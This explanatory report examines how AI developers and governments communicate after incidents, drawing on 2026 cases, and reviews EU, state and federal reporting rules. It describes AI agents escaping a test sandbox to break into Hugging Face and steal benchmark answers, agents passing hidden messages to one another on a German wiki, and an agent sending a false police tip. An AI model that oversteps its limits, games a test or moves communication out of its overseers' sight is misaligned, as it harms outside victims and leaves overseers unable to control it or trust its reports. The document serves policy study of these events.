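# Agreed rules for public statements by AI developers and government overseers after an incident or capability jump

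## What a joint communication protocol is and who takes part

A joint communication protocol is a written agreement, made in advance, on how AI developers and government overseers will issue public statements after an incident or a capability jump. An overseer is any government body that tests, regulates or investigates AI developers. An incident is an event in which an AI system acts outside its limits and may harm someone. A capability jump is a sudden rise in what a model can do, large enough to change the assessment of its risks, whether or not the model has harmed anyone.

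Incidents in 2026 showed a concrete need for joint communication protocols. That summer, OpenAI disclosed that its AI system had hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Other developers then reported incidents of their own, which the Associated Press collected in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In some of these cases, a company, a government and an outside research group each published an account, and each account left out different information.

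In a joint communication protocol, the parties agree in advance on the order in which they will speak, who may check a draft and for how long, and what happens when new facts overturn an earlier statement. The protocol can leave each party free to speak for itself and even to contradict the others in public. It covers only public statements, so engineers still need their own plan for containing an incident, and companies must still report whatever the law requires.

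### Four acts that go by one name

People say that a company "disclosed" an incident whether it shared technical knowledge with other experts, notified an authority, warned the people affected, or spoke to the public.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Information sharing is a continuing exchange that runs in several directions and needs no triggering event. The members signed an agreement of this sort in March 2025, limited to vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Incident reporting begins when a specific event meets a defined threshold, and the report goes only from company to authority. Here, "notification" means incident reporting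 in this sense.

The Forum wants to keep information-sharing between companies separate from mandatory reporting. It argues that companies will tell each other less if warning a rival's security team about a weakness could trigger a legal duty to report. This is plausible, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they have an obvious interest in defining narrowly what must be reported. The Forum's third category, incident response, covers containment and repair. None of the three categories covers public statements.

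In October 2026, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the federal standards body), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The last of the document's five stages lists coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly as three separate practices. The Forum's information sharing brings the total to four.

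| Act | From whom to whom | When | What the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Experts to one another, across companies and governments | Continuously, incident or not | Technical detail, under rules on how recipients may use it |
| Notification | Developer to an authority, often in confidence | After an event that crosses a threshold | Enough to judge severity and decide whether to step in |
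| Warning | Developer, evaluator or authority to an affected party | As soon as the recipient could act on it | Times, addresses, the systems involved, what to check |
| Public statement | Any party to everybody | Once the parties can say something useful | What happened, who is at risk, what nobody knows yet |

A developer that publishes details of an incident before warning the victim may point attackers to a weakness the victim has not yet fixed. A developer that notifies an authority in confidence has not informed the public, though it may later say truthfully that it "reported the incident promptly". One message can both warn the victim and notify an authority. The research lab Transluce did this when it told the Canadian government that AI agents had apparently tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada, because the government was both the victim and the authority.

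### The parties and what each of them knows

The Canadian case shows how knowledge of an incident can be split among the parties. According to ABC News, the attempts took place on 28 May and 9 June, and Transluce reported them on 28 September, more than three months later. Transluce said that it did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, though the tactics matched earlier activity that it had attributed to the company. The Canadian government said it was aware of the reports and had no sign that anyone had compromised its systems. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had given officials an initial briefing. These statements don't contradict each other, but someone who read all three would still not know whose agents made the attempts.

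The developer, the company that builds the model, normally knows the most about what happened. It holds the logs and training records, can stop the model, and decides what outsiders see. It may be tempted to publicise some facts and withhold others. Critics of the industry argue that many of the 2026 episodes resulted mainly from poor security at the companies, and a developer may prefer to talk about its model's surprising behaviour rather than a badly configured test. Alarming news of a capability jump is also good advertising. When OpenAI delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra, it described leaps in the model's ability to complete tasks alongside the unauthorised behaviour that had worried its researchers. Early in such an episode, hardly anyone outside the company can check whether it has given each the right emphasis.

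An affected party is a person or organisation outside the developer that the incident reached, whether or not it caused them harm. It may notice the damage before anyone else and still take the longest to understand it. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, while generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam and never reached the police. Anyone at the receiving end had little chance of recognising that an AI model had sent it, so the public account depended on Anthropic. Affected parties also have reasons to hold back, since admitting an intrusion exposes weak defences and worries customers. They have little formal power, though they can complain, sue or go to the press. In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about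 the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the October practices leave affected parties dangerously exposed.

Evaluators, such as Transluce, are independent organisations that test a developer's models or investigate its incidents. They can notice what a company has missed or not mentioned, but they often work from traces left on the open internet, so they hedge their attributions. Their power comes from publishing their findings. A striking finding brings them attention, but an evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test the next model has a reason to be gentle.

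An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and usually has no power to regulate. The two that matter most here are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Because institutes test some models before release, they may learn of a capability jump weeks before the public does. They typically get that access through voluntary agreements, which developers can decline to renew, so an institute that publicly contradicts a company risks losing that access.

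A regulator can compel answers and impose penalties within its legal authority. It tends to learn of an incident later than the developer, through a notification, and may then say very little because a careless public remark can damage an enforcement case. Outsiders easily mistake this for a judgement that nothing serious happened.

The office of the head of government usually has the least first-hand knowledge of any participant and draws the most public attention. It depends on briefings from agencies, and it has political reasons to reassure the public or to look tough. It can also change what all other government bodies say, including the terms they use, as happened in the United States in September 2026.

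### The American names since September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) as the official federal term. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA explainer whose title now uses the new term, lists the order as Executive Order 14434. The change applies to official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents across the executive branch, but not to statutes.

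Researchers and companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses humans. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order instead defines the term as whatever the US Code calls artificial intelligence, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That definition includes spam filters. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, adds that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

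The terminology matters in an emergency. The October practices define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has imposed. Someone who first sees that phrase in a news alert could reasonably conclude that a superhuman machine is loose. Government bodies also use different terms. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Giella found federal departments using both terms on the same web page. If a federal agency and a Californian agency each described the same event accurately, they could still appear to be describing separate events.

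The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and according to NIST, the commerce secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its name has since changed again, so older documents refer to the same body as CAISI. NIST describes it in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as industry's main contact point in the US government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and represents the United States abroad against foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome. NIST lists no enforcement power among these tasks. People disagree about how independently a body with these duties can speak.

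The Super Intelligence Force is newer and sits closer to the president. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*), and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Company leaders had signed an accord on super intelligence as Trump signed the renaming order, and the Force is meant to put that accord into practice with six developers, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The Force may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory body.

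*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which developers send the government early warnings of breaches, hacks and similar events. The Force's leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". But the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, and Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which falls well short of legally binding. In the terms used above, Michael's system is for notification, and an agreement on what anyone then tells the public would be separate.

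### Speed against accuracy

Crisis communicators had thought about timing long before AI companies needed to. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) trains health officials with a manual called Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication. Its introduction, *CERC* (2018), lists six principles, starting with "be first", because people often keep preferring the source that reached them first, and "be right", because accuracy builds credibility.

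The principles of speed and accuracy can conflict because, by the CDC's reasoning, people tend to hold on to the first account they hear. A late statement therefore struggles to displace any rumour that came before it, but an early statement that turns out to be wrong is also hard to correct.

On 13 November 2026, for example, a reported telecommunications failure grounded all flights in the United States. That afternoon a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, whether AI might be involved. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, reports that Mullin corrected "AI" to "SI", then said "you just cannot rule out anything at this point". The answer was quick and, because nobody had established the cause, accurate. But it left open the possibility of AI involvement without saying whether any evidence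 supported it. Waiting until the cause was known would have meant telling the public nothing useful while flights were grounded.

The CDC partly resolves this difficulty by saying that being right can include stating what is not known and what officials are doing to find out. It also tells organisations to decide before a crisis who must approve a statement and in what order. This advice is sensible, but the CDC wrote it mainly for people who speak for one organisation. After an AI incident there may be six parties, several with opposed interests, and no common superior to approve their statements. A capability jump also changes the timing. The CDC has a separate category, issues management, for cases where an organisation sees the news coming and can choose when to announce it. A developer with an unexpectedly strong model is often in that position, but the government may not be.

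During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities had no agreed rules for public statements and gave conflicting advice on masks. In early 2020 US health officials told the public not to buy them. The CDC reversed course in April, but the World Health Organization changed its advice only in June, so the two bodies contradicted each other for two months. The CDC's 2018 list of pitfalls had already included "mixed messages from multiple experts". Many people concluded that such bodies should agree beforehand on how to announce a change of mind or a disagreement.

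For AI developers and their overseers, that comes down to four questions, which the parties have to answer while nothing is on fire:

1. Who speaks first, and does the answer change when the developer is not the one who found the problem?
2. How do the parties mark what they are unsure of, and how do they correct a statement that turns out to be wrong?
3. When a developer and an overseer disagree about what happened or how serious it was, how does the public get to see the disagreement?
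4. What stops two parties from issuing announcements that contradict each other by accident?

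## How the 2026 Hugging Face and wiki incidents were announced

All four questions came up in the summer of 2026, and the parties had to improvise their answers. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and they broke in to get the benchmark's answers. Hugging Face noticed the break-in but did not know whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI did not know it had happened.

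### Hugging Face's notice of 16 July

Hugging Face made the first announcement, three days after the intrusion ended. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents that accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still working out whether the attack had affected customer data. It had told law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

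Hugging Face also wrote that it did not know which AI model had powered the attack, and suggested either a commercial model whose user had defeated its safeguards or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. Both suggestions were wrong, since the attacker was a model that its own developer was testing. But Hugging Face had said the model was unknown, so it had nothing to retract when the model was identified. Its phrase "several credentials" was less accurate. In its August report, OpenAI listed database credentials, messaging tokens and dozens of keys for outside services among the things the agents took.

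OpenAI read the notice and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, it wanted to know whether the attack had affected its data. At midday on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but the company's responders saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

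That exchange settled who was responsible. OpenAI did not say when Hugging Face had found the server name. If it was before 17 July, the two companies could have established responsibility three days earlier, in a conversation they were already having.

### OpenAI's statement of 21 July

The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model". Both ran with reduced safeguards for the test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a shorter version on social media, describing "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI called its findings preliminary. It gave no dates for the attack or its discovery of the attack, and did not explain how the two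 models had worked together.

One claim in the statement looks worse in light of the August report. Directly after describing the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team had discovered a burst of activity against OpenAI's own systems six days after the break-in ended. Hugging Face had detected the break-in, and OpenAI needed its help to link the two. The claim was defensible, but most readers would have thought that OpenAI detected the break-in.

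OpenAI also used the statement to promote its technology, presenting the incident as evidence that its models' hacking abilities work in the real world and encouraging defenders to apply for access to them. The statement included a chart from the UK's AISI comparing models on long hacking exercises. The chart was unrelated to the events at Hugging Face, but a hurried reader could easily have taken it as a government body's support for OpenAI's account.

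The two companies did coordinate that day. OpenAI's post ended with a quotation from Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thanking OpenAI for its collaboration. This praise is weak evidence because it came from the victim in OpenAI's own announcement, and OpenAI had just given Hugging Face special access to its models. But Hugging Face continued to speak publicly, and its next publication was far more detailed than OpenAI's.

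The timing also caused confusion. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had described a different incident only a day earlier, in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Both incidents were escapes by unnamed, unreleased models.

### Demands for detail

*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 24 July that outside experts wanted OpenAI to disclose more. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a policy centre at Georgetown University, wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asked for a transcript and wanted to know whether the top-level agent had been aware of the hacking. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the evaluator Redwood Research,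 posted 13 points for OpenAI to explore.

Some of the criticism was unfair. The security company Penligent listed eight things it said OpenAI had not disclosed, but OpenAI had outlined two of them on 21 July, namely the task it had assigned and the reason the models had targeted Hugging Face. The complaint about dates was stronger, because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had yet published the exact days of the attack. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists on 23 July that the company was still investigating. A spokesperson promised a technical report once the review was complete but gave no date.

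### Updates and corrections, 27 to 30 July

Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, supplied the dates. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July with contributions from OpenAI, is a technical timeline that ran to 23 pages when printed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face also named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the commercial models that had refused much of its forensic work. On 16 July, it had not named their maker.

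On 28 July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to the top of its original post. It now described the "pre-release model" as an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release and had since deactivated and encrypted. It identified the software that the agents had exploited to reach the internet as Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. It also said that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, which it did not name.

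OpenAI's delay in naming Artifactory was reasonable because on 21 July it was still working with the vendor on a fix. It also kept its original wording under the dated updates, so readers could see what had changed.

On 28 July OpenAI assured the public that the prototype was locked away. In its August report, it wrote that it had found one more version of the same model family and shut it down on 29 July. Strictly, the assurance had concerned only the prototype, but it was less complete than it looked. OpenAI's 29 July update covered only the outside advisers and evaluators helping with the review, so the public had to wait for the report, four weeks later, to read about the other version.

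Hugging Face handled a correction worse. In its timeline, it had described the agents penetrating an insecure test environment on an unnamed provider's infrastructure. On 28 July Reuters reported that the attack had affected a customer of the cloud platform Modal. Modal then had to explain itself in the press, although neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had named it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said a customer had left an interface open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was unharmed. On 29 July Hugging Face changed its post to make the same point, an edit Forlini described as quiet. Readers could presumably compare the versions on GitHub, where Hugging Face keeps its posts, but those who had already read the post had no reason to look again.

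### The Black Hat talk and the August report

On 5 August OpenAI gave a late-added talk at Black Hat, a security conference. The software developer Simon Willison made a written timeline from the video. His *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) traces the events back to a training run in early May and dates the agents' first access to the internet to 26 May. The talk also revealed the awkward way OpenAI had learned of its own part. Willison dates OpenAI's first approach to Hugging Face to 16 July, but OpenAI's report gives 17 July. Either the speakers or Willison got the date wrong by a day.

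The full technical report came out on 26 August, with a table of events timed to the minute. It settled whether more than two models had taken part in the Hugging Face intrusion. That had been unclear since 21 July, because OpenAI had written that the models "included" two and Brockman had stressed the word "combination" to reporters. According to the report, only two models took part in the intrusion, but a third, unreleased model from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra joined the later activity against OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's update of 28 July was still accurate, because it had ruled out the involvement of upcoming models only "in exploiting Hugging Face".

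OpenAI's report also contains the most damaging facts. In late May, staff had seen agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led responders to the ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In the report, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a summary published the same day as the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have", and called the incident a "warning shot". Two evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, also published their own findings that day.

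Readers can work out from the report's dates how long OpenAI took. Press accounts and politicians had put it at anywhere from a day to several days.

| Starting point | Date | Time until OpenAI's statement of 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Staff observe agents' messages and internet access | Late May | About eight weeks |
| Alert leads responders to the ExploitGym test | 27 June | 24 days |
| Agents first extract secrets from Hugging Face | 11 July | 10 days |
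| Hugging Face publishes its notice | 16 July | 5 days |
| OpenAI's monitoring tool raises the alarm | 19 July | 2 days |
| OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in | 20 July | 1 day |

OpenAI has preferred to quote the last row, which measures how fast it went public once it knew, and one day is very good. There was no break-in to announce in May or June, so the first two rows instead show how long OpenAI had warnings that it did not pass up to the people who could have acted on them. Anyone comparing developers' speed needs to know which of these rows a company is quoting.

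### The wiki

While OpenAI was explaining the Hugging Face incident, it had not announced another one. From 24 May its agents had been posting on DseWiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. They used it to pass one another answers to test questions. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective later reconstructed about 17,000 posts from the site's history.

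Their reconstruction suggests that somebody at OpenAI knew early. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site as a person would, and the editing stopped the next day. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down, though his timeline also shows a final burst of edits on 1 and 2 July. The visits do not prove that the company's leaders knew.

Reuters broke the story on Friday 4 September, 75 days after those visits, and the researchers published their report the same day. According to Reuters, OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. According to Nolan's (2026) summary in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them not to talk. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial did not address the allegation about executives.

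On Saturday OpenAI confirmed the incident in a post on X but did not disclose when it had learned of it. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question", OpenAI wrote, explaining that it normally reports misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what people intended, in research publications. It had followed the usual routine for security incidents after the Hugging Face break-in because the break-in had damaged the security of two companies. OpenAI conceded that misalignment had begun to have new effects in the real world, said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such behaviour, and promised a disclosure framework within weeks.

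The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed a European code of practice with reporting deadlines, so its claim that no standard existed needs qualifying. The claim still has some merit, because those deadlines apply to security breaches and serious harm, and a dormant wiki full of agents' posts is not clearly either. Even where the code applies, it requires only notification.

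Other evidence counts against OpenAI. It had publicised the GitHub episode on 20 July without waiting for a research paper, and that episode, in which agents posted on an outside website without permission, was much closer to the wiki incident than to a break-in. OpenAI's summary of 26 August described agents leaving notes in "some external system" and illustrated the pattern with an example labelled hypothetical, nine days before Reuters reported a real one. The "research" label explains how OpenAI filed the wiki incident internally, but not why the company wrote about the general pattern using a made-up example. The incident had also affected a moderator, who spent part of June deleting the posts.

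The reported number of posts changed as others repeated it. The researchers counted roughly 18,000 posts across several sites, about 17,000 of them on the German wiki DseWiki. The Next Web reported that all 18,000 were on DseWiki. A few days later, a senator's letter put the total at nearly 20,000. OpenAI's first statement did not include a count, so there was no official figure to check these against.

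TechSpot, citing Reuters, reports that investigators had found unauthorised messages on more than ten further websites, including other wikis and universities' link-shortening services. The activity was closer to spam than to hacking. OpenAI replied that its wider review had found nothing that matched the Hugging Face incident in severity or scale, nearly repeating its statement of 28 July. The July statement was probably true when OpenAI published it, but it did not indicate how many lesser incidents there were.

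### What government bodies said, and when

Hugging Face had informed law enforcement by 16 July, and Reuters reported that the agency was the FBI. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment on 23 July, and it was still declining on 29 July. As a result, the public could not establish when the government first knew.

Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July. On 5 August, the day OpenAI explained the attack at a conference, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was secretly developing safety measures with the companies and that lawmakers were calling its approach "ad-hoc".

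Members of Congress said more, though they mostly asked questions. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing. On 10 August, a group led by Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in a letter that OpenAI had not released its logs (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August.

Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient on 2 September. One unanswered question was how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but had not described or counted them. It had also not named any agency it had shared information with. The wiki story broke two days after Casar's letter. The footnote may have referred only to earlier events that OpenAI had already described in its August report, but members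 of Congress who had asked about similar cases still learned of the wiki incident from a news agency.

On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not disclose when the report had arrived. The date matters because a report sent before 4 September would mean that OpenAI had thought the matter serious enough for a regulator while telling the public nothing, whereas a later one would mean that the press had prompted it. Pat Ryan, a Democratic representative from New York, wrote on X that OpenAI had refused to tell him and Casar about other incidents. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, then asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering Europe, a question that the report's date would have helped to answer.

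In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked for a list of every website the agents had used (U.S. Senate, 2026). A Republican senator sent OpenAI 16 questions with a deadline, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. By then OpenAI was asking Congress to require companies to give written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. California's attorney general was reportedly investigating the Hugging Face hack, and 15 states had demanded that evidence be kept. On 22 September, CyberScoop's *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump had defended his light-touch policy on AI, citing competition with China.

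### Failures for a protocol to prevent

| Failure | What happened | Who paid for it | What the parties would have to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late attribution | Hugging Face and OpenAI were in contact on 17 July but did not connect their evidence until 20 July | Hugging Face and its users, who spent five days guarding against an unknown attacker | How a victim and the developers can compare technical evidence within hours |
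| Silence | OpenAI did not announce the wiki incident until Reuters reported it | The site's moderator, and members of Congress who had asked about similar cases | When a developer must speak even if it thinks the harm is small |
| Piecemeal correction | Hugging Face edited its account of Modal without a notice, and OpenAI's July updates left out the model version it shut down on 29 July | Modal, and anyone who relied on an earlier version | Where changes appear, and who has to hear about them |
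| Category dispute | OpenAI treated the wiki as research, outside its routine for security incidents | Everyone who assumed that OpenAI's incident reports covered all its incidents | Who decides the category, and what the public hears while the parties disagree |

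## What must be reported, to whom, and what may be published

OpenAI called the wiki a research matter and the Hugging Face break-in a security matter. Such labels help decide which reporting rules apply, but the rules have gaps. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its model has broken out of a test. The binding duties come from the European Union, a few US states and the US stock market regulator, and all other reporting is voluntary.

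### European rules

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

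The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines "undue delay" with specific deadlines. Signatories must send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They must then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but Article 55 binds companies whether or not they sign.

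It is still unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in counted as a serious incident. It killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, so it arguably falls outside the Act's definition, though the Commission's non-binding guidelines do include cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the break-in anyway. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office then judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI may therefore be under investigation over the quality of a report it didn't have to file, which gives other companies' lawyers a reason to advise against reporting in doubtful cases.

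Article 73 of the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks patients in an emergency. The company that sells the system must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. It has 15 days to report, but only ten after a death and two after a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of fundamental rights. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and Article 73 has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect. Even then, it would rarely cover a model that escapes during testing, because nobody has built that model into a product. It would matter when a hospital's software fails, though the company that has to report may not be the one that trained the model.

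### American state laws

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

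The definition has four parts. Three require that harm has already occurred: a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes death or injury, a loss of control that causes death or injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk". The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test built to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The threshold for "catastrophic" is high. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with SB 53, describes these risks as ones that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

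California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would cover most of the events of 2026. It would also produce a great many reports. Many of the companies' own researchers think that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

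SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of them without names. The law also prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This provision does not require a company to make any announcement.

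A capability jump on its own triggers none of these duties. SB 53 comes closest by requiring the largest developers to send the state a summary of their risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months. If a developer discovers an unexpected capability the day after sending a summary, the state may not hear about it for three months. In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model passes 10²⁵ training operations, a threshold that measures computing power rather than capability.

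### The rule for listed companies

In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, the form on which companies with shares on a US exchange announce important events. A company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would care about it. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The filing is public immediately and must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business.

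Item 1.05 fits AI incidents awkwardly because it covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data. When a developer's agent breaks into someone else's network, the victim may have to file while the developer does not. In 2025 a group of banking associations asked the SEC to withdraw the item, arguing that disclosure during an attack helps the attackers and hampers investigators. Because regulators can change or withdraw such rules, the parties to a joint communication protocol should refer to the rules by name and look up the current deadlines instead of copying them into their agreement.

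### Voluntary commitments

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they accepted four layers of control over their most advanced models: monitoring during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. Reports under the accord go to the directors. None of the four layers covers telling the public or sets a deadline for telling the government. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That is a journalist's summary, but a company that feels it has agreed to project optimism will be reluctant to announce a break-in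 quickly.

The guidance that CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued on 16 October comes closer to the subject. Its last three practices, 8 to 10, cover affected parties, the government and the public. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the agencies also opened channels for companies to report incidents and near misses to them. The guidance advises companies on their own announcements, but it cannot bind a government agency in what the agency announces.

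The agencies have also described their main term, "control incident", in two ways. In their guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA define it as an incident that "may or may not affect an external party". In its press release four days later, the NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts". A model that gets past its restrictions and is stopped before it reaches anyone else would count under the guidance and arguably not under the press release. A developer can hardly be blamed for choosing the narrower, more convenient definition when the NSA itself has published it.

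Affected parties need a reliable way to receive reports, as well as a practice that names them. When one of OpenAI's agents breached the Medicare statistics portal in Australia, the company waited a month to tell the government and then, Fischer and Presta write, emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. The October guidance advises developers to set up channels for receiving reports from outsiders. The Medicare incident shows that developers also need channels for reporting to governments, with a named person at each government who expects the message.

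OpenAI published its own rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI says it will publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer, and OpenAI gave no deadline for them. It may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal or disclosure obligations can delay the details. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders within OpenAI.

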